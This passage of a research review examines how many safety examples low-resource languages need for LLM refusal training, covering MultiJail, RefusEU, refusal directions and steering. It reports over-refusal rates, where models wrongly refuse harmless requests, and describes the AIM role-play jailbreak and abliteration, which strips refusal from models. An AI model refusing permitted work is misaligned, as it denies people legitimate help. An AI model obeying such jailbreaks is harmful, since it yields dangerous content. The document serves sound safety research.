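Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT with three passes through safety data that it had written and translated itself, using their Self-Defence method, described in the first section. Its average unsafe rate on MultiJail's nine non-English languages then fell from 10.19% to 3.95% on plain requests. With AIM, an English jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character, the rate fell from 80.92% to 60.00%.

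We can learn little about any one language from these averages. Before training, Bengali and Thai accounted for half of the unsafe replies to plain requests. Even if both had fallen to zero, the average would still have been 5.0%, so at least one of the other seven languages must have improved. But a language that started low, such as Chinese at 2.2%, could contribute little to the drop. Every language also received the same number of examples, and the examples were translations of one another, so Thai may have improved partly because of the Korean or English versions.

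Deng and colleagues then varied the share of safety examples in the training data and tested the models on 30 MultiJail prompts per language. The counts below are correct only if the total stayed at 50 pairs per language. The last column gives average accuracy on two multilingual tests of reasoning and common sense.

| Safety share | Safety and ordinary pairs per language | Safe replies, plain requests | Safe replies, with the jailbreak | Accuracy on general tasks |
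|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 50 | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 15 and 35 | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 35 and 15 | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 50 and 0 | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

On plain requests, the first 15 safety examples produced about 70% of the total gain, which looks like the start of a plateau. With the jailbreak, the first 15 produced no gain, and the rate was still improving at 50. However, these experiments varied the share of safety examples in the training data, so adding them meant removing ordinary ones. By the last row, no ordinary examples were left, which might explain some of the model's extra caution and its lower accuracy. Deng and colleagues suggest that usefulness also fell because most of the safety responses were brief rejections with little explanation.

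The first row also suggests that much of the improvement against the jailbreak may have come from fine-tuning itself rather than the safety examples, perhaps because fine-tuning made the model less likely to play the character. ChatGPT gave safe replies to 17.6% of the non-English jailbreak prompts before any fine-tuning and 37.0% after fine-tuning on ordinary pairs alone, although the second figure comes from a smaller sample that included English. For plain requests, the 15 safety examples do seem to have been responsible for the gain. The model trained only on ordinary pairs gave safe replies to 82.3% of these requests, somewhat fewer than the 86.9% for the original ChatGPT in the nine non-English languages.

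*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports that Aakanksha and colleagues (2024) collected adversarial prompts in eight languages and tried both SFT and DPO with different proportions of safety samples. Inferring the number of safety examples from proportions would present the same difficulty here.

### Manacá: a fixed dose with more or less ordinary data

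*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Portuguese model of the same name, with 1.7 billion parameters, which a Brazilian national laboratory trained from scratch. The researchers trained it on 1,539 refusals, generated from 465 harmful seed requests, and 280 examples of helping with harmless requests. They held these numbers fixed while raising the share of general data in the mix from 10% (about 200 examples) to 60% (about 2,700), so refusals fell from roughly three quarters of the mix to one third.

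The model refused all 16 harmful test requests with 10% to 30% general data, 15 at 40%, 14 at 50% and 15 at 60%. Over-refusal changed more, with the model wrongly refusing 11 of 34 harmless requests at 10% general data, 3 at 40%, 2 at 50% and 4 at 60%. The researchers recommend about 40% but warn that the small differences between the last few points could be noise. They trained only one model for each mix.

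The sweep shows that general data can remove most of the over-refusal with little loss of safety, even when the number of refusals is fixed. It doesn't show how many refusals Portuguese needs, because every model had 1,539. A change in the share of general data can also distort sweeps that vary the number of refusals. An earlier attempt increased the seed requests from 50 to 465 without adding general data, whose share fell from 49% to 11%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to half of the harmless requests. Someone looking only at the number of refusals would have blamed their increase. When the researchers restored the general share and kept the same 1,539 refusals, over-refusal fell to 24%.

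On a larger test of 218 harmful requests, the final model refused between 1% and 3% before safety training and 97.2% after training on 1,539 safety examples. Menezes and colleagues read the six remaining replies and found that only one really complied. This many examples can therefore teach refusal to a small, mainly Portuguese model that refused almost nothing before. The model may have needed far fewer, but the paper reports no results for smaller numbers of examples in the same mix.

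Preference pairs did much worse. The team tried DPO twice on the first generation of the model and once on the second, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model rated the refusal above the harmful answer almost every time during training, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The second-generation attempt drew on a public set of about 28,400 preference pairs, roughly 18 times the number of refusals that later worked with SFT.

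Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO's training measurements compare two complete responses, while a model writing freely has to choose its first word. If the model is much more likely to comply than refuse, it can learn to rate a refusal higher without ever beginning one. Katsumata and colleagues got a clear gain from DPO, but they applied it to a model that had already learned to refuse through SFT.

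### None against 2,889 in six European languages

The most detailed results by language come from RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Krasnodębska and colleagues used 2,889 DPO pairs per language for training and 1,400 prompts per language for testing. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which others had removed the refusals by abliteration, which finds the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions and removes that direction from the model's computations. After abliteration, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 59% of the harmful prompts on average, and the 70-billion-parameter model with 68%.

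One training mix had pairs in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Another added the same number of pairs, 2,889, in each of six languages that the study classes as low-resource. Comparing the two mixes shows how often models comply with harmful requests in each of those six languages with and without the added pairs.

| Language | 8B model, no pairs in the language | 8B model, 2,889 pairs | 70B model, no pairs in the language | 70B model, 2,889 pairs |
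|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 1.8% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Czech | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Slovak | 5.0% | 9.2% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Slovenian | 3.1% | 1.8% | 11.1% | 1.5% |
| Lithuanian | 5.7% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Latvian | 5.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

For the larger model, pairs in the language itself clearly helped in five of the six languages. Slovenian improved most, by nearly ten percentage points, while Polish had no room to improve. For the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, harmful compliance rose in every language except Slovenian. The results show that the mix with all 12 languages gave the lowest rates only for the larger model, although the study reports that it did so for both. For the smaller model, that mix had the highest average rate of the four main mixes tested.

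There were enough test prompts that sampling error cannot explain a rise like the one in Slovak, though variation between training runs might. The mix with all 12 languages also had twice as many pairs in total, so the model trained for longer, and all six languages gained their pairs at once. The effect of the 2,889 Slovak pairs alone is therefore unknown.

These models had also learned to refuse before abliteration, so the experiment resembles the repairs in the previous section more than it resembles training a base model. Pairs in the six larger languages alone cut average compliance in the other six from 59% to 3.9% in the smaller model and from 69% to 5.2% in the larger. Most of the fall therefore came before training included any pairs in those other six languages. The experiment tested only one amount above zero, so it doesn't show whether 500 pairs would have worked as well as 2,889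 for Slovenian or any other language.

A looser comparison of the same type comes from Deng and colleagues, who tested SeaLLM-v2, a model whose developers gave it further pre-training and fine-tuning in Southeast Asian languages. Its unsafe rate on plain requests was 2.9% in Vietnamese, 4.4% in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, but 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili, which its developers had not targeted. Deng and colleagues credit language-specific safety tuning for the lower rates. The additional pre-training may be just as important, because the model also gave invalid responses to about 60% of the Bengali and Swahili prompts.

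### The Hindi result did not measure safety

A claim about Hindi appears to give the clearest answer to how much data a language needs. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that 40,000 filtered Hindi examples matched or exceeded the "alignment performance" of 200,000 unfiltered ones. Because the review is about safety, a reader would naturally take this to mean that the smaller set made the model equally safe.

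In the original experiment, reported in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could translate training data into Hindi without damaging code, formulas and web links. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model on 200,000 English examples and different amounts of translated Hindi data. They then tested its Hindi on open-ended questions, school mathematics, precise instructions and conversation, but did not measure refusals.

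| Hindi examples added | Open-ended questions (out of 5) | Mathematics | Following instructions | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 30.1% | 44.2% | 3.44 |
| 20,000 filtered | 4.12 | 38.7% | 45.4% | 4.32 |
| 40,000 filtered | 4.29 | 40.8% | 45.9% | 4.67 |
| 60,000 filtered | 4.29 | 42.2% | 45.4% | 4.30 |
| 100,000 filtered | 4.15 | 40.9% | 46.4% | 4.62 |
| 200,000 unfiltered | 4.18 | 43.4% | 43.8% | 4.43 |

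The 40,000 filtered examples did better than the 200,000 unfiltered ones on every test except mathematics. Paul and colleagues put the saturation point at around 60,000. They use "alignment" to mean training a model to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer, and safety is a small part of that training.

Unsafe samples, included to teach the model to refuse, made up about 5% of the researchers' total data. If the same share held within the Hindi data, 40,000 examples would contain about 2,000 safety examples and 20,000 would contain about 1,000. Even the smallest amount would then be near the point where most English curves flatten, so this design would have been poorly suited to finding a saturation point even if it had included a safety test. The researchers translated the safety examples into Hindi with Google's translation service instead of a language model, because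 language models often refuse to translate harmful text. On the rest of the data, Google's translations scored lower for fluency.

### What can be compared with what

Of the training studies that Lemofouet and colleagues summarise, they present only the Hindi one as a comparison between amounts of data. They describe a study in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, that compares SFT, DPO and a related method. They also describe large data sets for Southeast Asian languages, but these train guard models, which screen requests and replies and may need different training from the assistants they protect. For Korean, Arabic and Chinese, Self-Defence uses only one small amount of data, mixed with data in nine other languages. A later section discusses measurement problems in a Hausa study with 3,000 and 10,000 examples.

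The Japanese count sweep tests the two nonzero amounts of safety data needed to estimate a saturation point, but it covers only one language. RefusEU uses one test across many languages but includes only one nonzero amount. Comparing the 1,464 Japanese examples with the 1,539 Portuguese ones would be meaningless because the models, tests and definitions of harm all differ. The table therefore marks the comparisons that each experiment supports by itself.

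| Language and model | What changed | Outcome | Had it levelled off? | Legitimate comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, LLM-jp-13B-v2.0 | 0, 762 and 1,464 distinct examples | Violations of 44.5%, 35.7% and 27.4% | No | Between doses in Japanese |
| Japanese, llm-jp-3-13b | 0 to 1,024 copies of 1,464 examples | Harmful replies fell from 18.5% to 5.9% at 16 copies, then stayed between 4.5% and 6.7% | Yes, for copies | Between amounts of repetition, but not between doses |
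| Nine languages, ChatGPT | Before and after Self-Defence, with 15 safety examples per language | Unsafe replies fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, and from 80.9% to 60.0% with a jailbreak | Unknown | Before and after, for the average only |
| Ten languages, ChatGPT | Safety share of 0%, 30%, 70% and 100% | Safe replies rose from 82.3% to 97.7%, and from 37.0% to 83.7% with a jailbreak | Not with the jailbreak | Between mixes of safety and ordinary data |
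| Portuguese, Manacá | 0 and 1,539 refusals | Refusals rose from 1–3% to 97.2% | Unknown | With and without safety training |
| Portuguese, Manacá | General data from 10% to 60%, with 1,539 refusals throughout | 14 to 16 of 16 harmful requests refused | Does not apply | Between amounts of ordinary data at one dose |
| Six European languages, Llama 3.1 without refusals | 0 and 2,889 DPO pairs per language | Average compliance fell from 5.2% to 0.8% in the 70B model and rose from 3.9% to 6.0% in the 8B model | Unknown | With and without pairs in all six languages, for each model |
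| Hindi, 4B model | 0 to 200,000 examples, mostly ordinary | No test of refusals | Only for general ability | None for safety |

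## Why a few examples in a low-resource language might be enough

The training studies do not establish how many examples a low-resource language needs, but research on the internal workings of models gives a reason to expect few. A model that refuses reliably in English may recognise a harmful request in Swahili and answer it anyway. If so, training would only have to connect that recognition to a refusal, without teaching the model what is harmful. The evidence for this is good in some models and languages and poor in others.

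### Directions for harmfulness and refusal

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models. Removing it, as abliteration does, stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. This account is simplified, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

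Aziz and colleagues built their direction in the same way. They recorded the activations h(x) at the last token of each prompt x, and averaged them separately over harmful prompts (μ_H) and harmless prompts (μ_N). The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The harmfulness score of a prompt measures how far its activations lie along this direction:

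s(x) = h(x) · v

Arditi and colleagues call the same kind of difference a refusal direction. In a model that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, this difference can reflect both how the model recognizes harm and how it prepares to refuse, so the two names often refer to nearly the same thing.

### Recognition without refusal

Aziz and colleagues found that three models refused, on average, 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Between the high- and low-resource languages, refusal fell from 85.6% to 28.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 83.5% to 32.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. The drop was smaller in Google's Gemma 2 9B, from 94.5% to 70.3%.

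To test whether the models still recognised the harm, the researchers computed a single direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusal of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal. They then scored the low-resource prompts along it and calculated the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 for most of these languages, including several in which the models seldom refused.

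However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages tended to score lower than harmful prompts in high-resource languages, though still higher than harmless prompts in the same language. When the researchers added the direction in Qwen, refusal in low-resource languages recovered, but they had to add more of it for refusal to peak.

The researchers told the automatic judge to count invalid replies as non-refusals, which weakens the claim that models recognise harm and then answer anyway. Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic, but some of its other replies may have been useless.

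### A threshold that suits English

The effect of a downward shift is easiest to see with invented scores. Suppose that a model refuses whenever a prompt scores above 5.5.

| Language | Scores of five harmful prompts | Scores of five harmless prompts | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Language L | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 of 5 |

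Every harmful prompt in language L scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1, just as in English. The model still answers three of the five harmful prompts because the refusal threshold is too high for L. If the threshold were lowered to 2.5, the model would refuse all five without refusing any harmless prompts.

Someone who has one harmful and one harmless example in language L could put the threshold halfway between their scores. Scores of 5 and 0 give a threshold of exactly 2.5. Scores of 7 and 2 give 4.5, which makes the model miss two harmful prompts, and scores of 3 and −2 give 0.5, which makes it refuse two harmless ones. A single pair therefore usually helps, but an unrepresentative pair can put the threshold too high or too low.

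More generally, suppose that the scores in each class have a standard deviation of σ, and that the threshold goes halfway between the average scores of b harmful and b harmless examples. The standard error of the threshold is then

σ / √(2b)

Whether a few examples are enough depends on how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts in the language. A threshold set midway between the averages of the two classes' examples is typically off by 0.71σ with one example per class, 0.5σ with two and 0.125σ with 32, where σ is the standard deviation of each class. If the classes have bell-shaped distributions with centres 4σ apart, the best threshold misclassifies about 2% of each class, and one that is off by 0.71σ misclassifies about 10% of one class and almost none of the other, so a few examples are nearly as good as many. If the centres are only 1σ apart, even the best threshold misclassifies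 31% of each class, and more examples can't bring the average error below that.

### Calibration with one to 32 examples

Aziz and colleagues tried this kind of calibration on the real scores. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1, a measure that penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, and repeated each test with ten random samples. Thresholds taken from high-resource languages were often badly placed, especially for Qwen and Llama. Setting the threshold with one or two examples per class in the target language often improved the results on new prompts. Using the same examples to compute a new direction usually worked less well, so the existing direction supplied information that the examples alone did not.

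The researchers then built a classifier that uses ten directions instead of one, and used it to steer the models during text generation. They added the harmfulness direction to the activations when the classifier labeled a prompt harmful, and removed it when the classifier labeled the prompt harmless. They measured the result by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

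| Model | Selectivity, unmodified | Steered, no examples in the language | Steered, 32 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

For Qwen and Gemma, about four-fifths or more of the gain came before the classifier had seen any examples in the target language. Llama got worse until it had target-language examples, and then clearly improved. Its calibration also carried over poorly between languages. When its classifier was calibrated on one low-resource language, the average F1 was 0.80 on that language and 0.63 on the others. For Gemma, both figures were 0.91.

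Steering with 32 examples per class raised the models' refusal rate from 43.9% to 67.2% on harmful prompts and from 9.9% to 12.7% on harmless ones. After steering, Gemma refused 91% of harmful prompts, close to its rate in high-resource languages, but Llama refused only 48%.

Two rival steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, had average selectivities of 33.6 and 6.8 when given the same data. The unmodified models averaged 34.0, so CAST made almost no difference on this measure and AdaSteer lowered it sharply. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AdaSteer, which averages about 29 across the same results when it uses its own released training data, though that is still below the unmodified models.

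The method also raised refusal rates for harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited for Indonesia, from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. The prompts were in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The main result is therefore less likely to depend on machine translation. However, these tests did not measure how often steering caused the models to refuse harmless requests.

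The models did not always refuse harmful prompts that the classifier had recognised. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts for Qwen, but Qwen still failed to refuse many of these after the researchers added the direction. These failures amounted to 52.1% of all harmful prompts. Across the six languages, such failures made up two-thirds of Qwen's remaining non-refusals, half of Llama's and only 6% of Gemma's. A better classifier threshold could therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining non-refusals, but at most about a third of Qwen's.

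### Why calibration is not a fine-tuning curve

Aziz and colleagues left every model parameter unchanged and used a separate classifier to decide when to intervene. Without that classifier, the models would answer as before. These results therefore don't show that the effect of fine-tuning levels off somewhere below 32 examples.

The examples also differ from safety fine-tuning examples in that each is a prompt labelled "harmful" or "harmless", with no refusal for the model to imitate. Half of them are harmless, because a threshold has to separate the two groups. The few target-language examples supplemented 4,000 labelled prompts in the ten high-resource languages.

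Fine-tuning changes a great many parameters instead of adjusting a single threshold, so a model might need hundreds of examples to make a change that one number could describe. Unlike calibration, fine-tuning can also improve the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The calibration results suggest that a model may lack very little information about when to refuse in a new language, which would make a small k plausible in the simple curve r(n), but they don't measure how efficiently fine-tuning would supply that information. The one-example repair in English is closer to a fine-tuning test, but that model had already learned to refuse in English.

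### Harder tests of recognition

A model can only recognise harm in a request it understands. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues' test may also have been too easy. Their harmful prompts ask for things like defamatory articles, while their harmless ones are ordinary instructions from Alpaca. A model could tell these apart by topic or by a few alarming words. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They trained a classifier on Qwen's activations on English prompts and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. The table compares their results with how often the same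 model refused harmful prompts in Aziz and colleagues' study.

| Language | AUC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUC, look-alike harmless prompts | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 89.5% |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 85.1% |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 85.7% |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 81.3% |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 82.5% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 66.3% |
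| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 22.9% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 4.4% |

On the easy test, the classifier does almost as well in Amharic as in English. On the hard test, it barely beats chance in Amharic, and its scores rank the languages in nearly the same order as their refusal rates. We would expect this if weak recognition were one cause of the missing refusals, but the hard-test scores and refusal rates could both simply reflect how much training text the model had in each language. Balani and Panda point out that a new threshold can restore refusals even when the signal is weak, so the success of calibration does not prove that recognition is intact.

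Translation might explain part of the drop. Some look-alike questions depend on English double meanings, such as "shoot a photo", and a translation can lose the harmless meaning. Balani and Panda checked for this by translating the prompts back into English and scoring their similarity to the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed a similar pattern. So poor translation is unlikely to explain the whole drop, although a general similarity score could miss a lost double meaning.

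In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) got a more favourable result from another demanding comparison. They made a harmless twin for each of 385 harmful prompts by replacing the harmful phrases and keeping the structure and length. Classifiers trained separately in each language had an AUC of at least 0.85 in 13 languages, including Swahili and Hindi. The classifiers did much worse only in the lowest of four resource tiers, and were close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Ifebi and colleagues describe the usual failure as "subthreshold activation", in which the model represents the harm, but too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

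Balani and Panda trained their classifier only in English, while Ifebi and colleagues used about 300 pairs in the language under test. Swahili activations may therefore contain information about harm that a classifier trained in English detects poorly. One or two examples would not be enough to find a new direction that carries this information, but a few hundred might be. The classifiers could also have learned to detect the replaced words, which is a simpler task than judging a request as a whole.

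### Do languages share a refusal direction?

A few examples can more easily connect recognition in one language to refusals learned in another if both languages use a similar refusal direction. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal directions in 14 languages were roughly parallel. Removing one computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai made the models comply with harmful prompts in the other languages too. But the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, and Wang and colleagues attributed the missing refusals to this. Adding a refusal direction had the least effect in Yoruba, the language in which the models complied most.

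Ivanova tested three more languages on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The English direction helps even in languages where the model rarely refuses, but not enough to make the model safe.

Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik worked poorly. Removing the English direction raised compliance in English from 5% to nearly 100%, while removing the Bashkir one raised it only to 6%. Because compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already high, Ivanova also calculated how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

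Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the compliance rate as a fraction. By this measure, the Bashkir and Tajik directions had almost no effect, or a negative one, on either language. This is not surprising, since there is little refusal to measure when a model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir. However, the Bashkir and Tajik signals resembled the English one most closely at layers other than the one Ivanova had used to extract the directions. At the extraction layer, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. A test at a single layer can therefore miss a signal that exists elsewhere in the model.

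The most pessimistic results come from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected translations of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and also rewrote them to suit the local culture. For each language, the researchers took the difference r between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and calculated how much of the English difference it retained:

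retained component = 100 × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

This equals the cosine of the angle between the two differences, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths and by 100. A language can therefore lose the English signal because its own difference points in another direction, is shorter, or both. In 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, the translated prompts retained less than 10%, and six of these figures were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Prompts rewritten for the local culture gave similar results.

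*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports very different results for Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the main Indian languages. At a middle layer, the harmfulness directions of five Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90 with the English one. The difference vectors behind the Indian-language directions were only about 60% to 67% as long as the English one, so by the measure of Oppong and colleagues these languages would retain more than half of the English signal. The harmfulness direction was nearly at right angles to the late change in activations that accompanied a refusal, so recognising harm and writing a refusal were separate steps in this model. Adding the harmfulness direction at every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones.

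These languages are not low-resource for Sarvam, because its developers designed it to handle them. The contrast with the African languages suggests that a shared signal depends on how much the model learned about a language before safety fine-tuning.

### Whether the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the retained component depends on their size. Suppose the average harmful prompt scores 10 points higher than the average harmless one in English, and 1 point higher in another language. The second language retains only 10% of the English signal, but if its scores vary by only 0.2 points within each class, its AUC is nearly 1. A result like this would support both Oppong and colleagues' finding of severe signal loss and Aziz and colleagues' argument that a new threshold is enough.

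The negative values are harder to reconcile because they mean that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. Oppong and colleagues found negative values for Amharic in both Qwen and Llama, where Aziz and colleagues found separation well above chance. Differences in method could explain this. Oppong and colleagues measured every model at layer 16 and used English alone, while Aziz and colleagues chose a layer for each model by testing which one affected refusal and pooled ten languages. The harmful prompts also came from different collections.

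Oppong and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results are correlations. Their interpretation is close to that of Aziz and colleagues. They think the models encode the harmful meaning but do not pass it on to the mechanism that produces refusals. In one of their examples, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent, correct Swahili.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) also borrowed the English direction, using no examples in the target languages, and had mixed success. With the direction added, Llama 3.1 70B refused nearly every harmful prompt in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, but Llama 3 8B also refused nearly every harmless one. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of the apparent refusals that Faruna read were statements of uncertainty about the language. In Arabic, the method usually reduced refusal.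 The study's figures should be treated with caution because it reports an Arabic refusal rate of only 11% for Qwen2.5-7B before steering, while Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5% for the instruction-tuned version.

The case for needing only a few examples is strongest where a model understands the language and can separate harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes, but still answers the harmful ones. Gemma in Burmese may be such a case, though nobody has tested it on look-alikes. Calibration raised its refusal rate from 54.9% to 85.1% on harmful prompts, and only from 3.8% to 5.8% on harmless ones. Qwen in Amharic is a much weaker candidate, because a classifier trained on English could barely separate the look-alike prompts and adding the direction often failed to produce a refusal.

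Researchers could test this by measuring separation and refusal in each language, then fine-tuning copies of one model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 safety examples per language. If missing connections are the main problem, languages with good separation and low refusal should improve within the first few examples, and languages with poor separation should improve more slowly. No known study has run this experiment.

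## How safety examples in other languages count

Deng and colleagues trained their model on 15 safety examples in Korean and 15 in each of nine other languages. If the examples in the other languages also made the model refuse more often in Korean, then Korean received more than 15 examples' worth of training. Counting only a language's own examples would then make the language look easier to cover than it is.

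### Effective dose

A simple piece of bookkeeping adds the help from other languages:

E(L) = n(L) + Σ w(j→L) · n(j)

Here E(L) is the effective dose for language L, n(L) is the number of safety examples in L itself, and the sum runs over every other language j in the training data. The transfer weight w(j→L) is the number of examples in L that one example in j is worth. If the weight from Thai to Korean is 0.5, two Thai examples do as much for Korean as one Korean example. A weight of zero means no transfer, and a negative weight means training in j makes the model less safe in L. For Deng and colleagues' model, the effective dose in Korean would be 15 if every weight were zero and 150 if every weight were one.

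To estimate the weight from Thai to Korean, researchers could fine-tune some copies of a model on increasing numbers of Korean examples and other copies on increasing numbers of Thai ones, then test them all in Korean. If 1,000 Thai examples lowered the harmful-compliance rate as far as 300 Korean examples did, the weight would be 0.3. Researchers can test each copy in every language, so 12 languages with four dataset sizes each would take 48 training runs and yield 132 weights, but no known study has done this.

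The formula also assumes that the effects of examples add up, but they may not. A Slovak translation of a Czech example may teach a model little if it has already trained on the original, and transfer may shrink as the total number of examples grows. Researchers could test the assumption by training models on mixtures of languages and comparing the results with the formula's predictions. The sum should also include any safety training the model has already had, but developers rarely publish the amounts.

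### How transfer hides the dose a language needs

Suppose that refusals follow the simple curve r(n) from the first section, and let T be the dose that language L receives from other languages. The curve and its saturation point become

r(n) = p + (s − p) · exp(−(n + T)/k)

saturation point = k · ln((s − p)/m) − T

with a saturation point of zero if T is large enough. Transfer leaves k and the plateau p unchanged, but it moves the start of the curve downwards. Every unit of T removes one example from the number that the language appears to need.

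The table applies this to a hypothetical language with a starting rate of 60%, a plateau of 2%, a k of 300 and a margin of one percentage point. The training data also includes 43 other languages with an average transfer weight of 0.25.

| Examples in each of the other 43 languages | Transferred dose | Rate with no examples in the language | Apparent saturation point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.0% | about 1,220 examples |
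| 50 | 538 | 11.7% | about 680 examples |
| 100 | 1,075 | 3.6% | about 140 examples |
| 200 | 2,150 | 2.0% | 0 examples |

The language and the model are the same in every row, but a researcher who ignored transfer could conclude that the language needs 1,220 examples, 140 or none, depending on what else was in the mix. Comparisons between languages can also mislead, because a language that benefits from many others in the mix will seem to need fewer examples than one that benefits from none.

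### Training on one European language at a time

The closest thing to a set of measured weights comes from RefusEU. Besides the mixes described earlier, Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter abliterated Llama on each of the 12 languages separately, with 2,889 DPO pairs each time, and tested every resulting model in all 12. With only one dose per language, nobody can read the weights off the curves. But if we assume the simple curve and a plateau, a rough estimate is

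w(j→L) = ln((s − p)/(r_j − p)) / ln((s − p)/(r_L − p))

where r_j is the harmful-compliance rate in L after training on language j, and r_L is the rate after training on L itself. The rate in Latvian was 53.9% before training.

| Training language | Harmful compliance in Latvian | Weight if the plateau is 0% | Weight if the plateau is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.2% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| French | 7.3% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
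| Latvian | 8.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Lithuanian | 13.8% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Polish | 19.6% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Portuguese | 26.1% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

English pairs did slightly more for Latvian than Latvian pairs did, but Latvian pairs did much less for English than English pairs did. The model trained on Latvian complied with 35.0% of harmful requests in English, compared with 0.9% for the model trained on English. Assuming a plateau of zero, this gives Latvian pairs a weight of only about 0.2 for English. In the other 11 languages, the English-trained model complied with an average of 2.7% of requests and the Latvian-trained model with 22.0%.

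Poor data may explain some of this. In an audit of 100 pairs per language, a reviewer judged the rejected answer dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones. But French also scored 63, and French pairs transferred well. The model may also have originally learned to refuse mostly in English, which would make English pairs best at recovering what abliteration had suppressed. In that case the weights would be different for a base model.

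Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. The full results support this if we exclude English, French and German, which transferred well to most languages. Among the remaining source languages, Spanish and Portuguese were the best sources for each other. The best source for each of Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian was another Slavic language, and the best for Latvian was Lithuanian.

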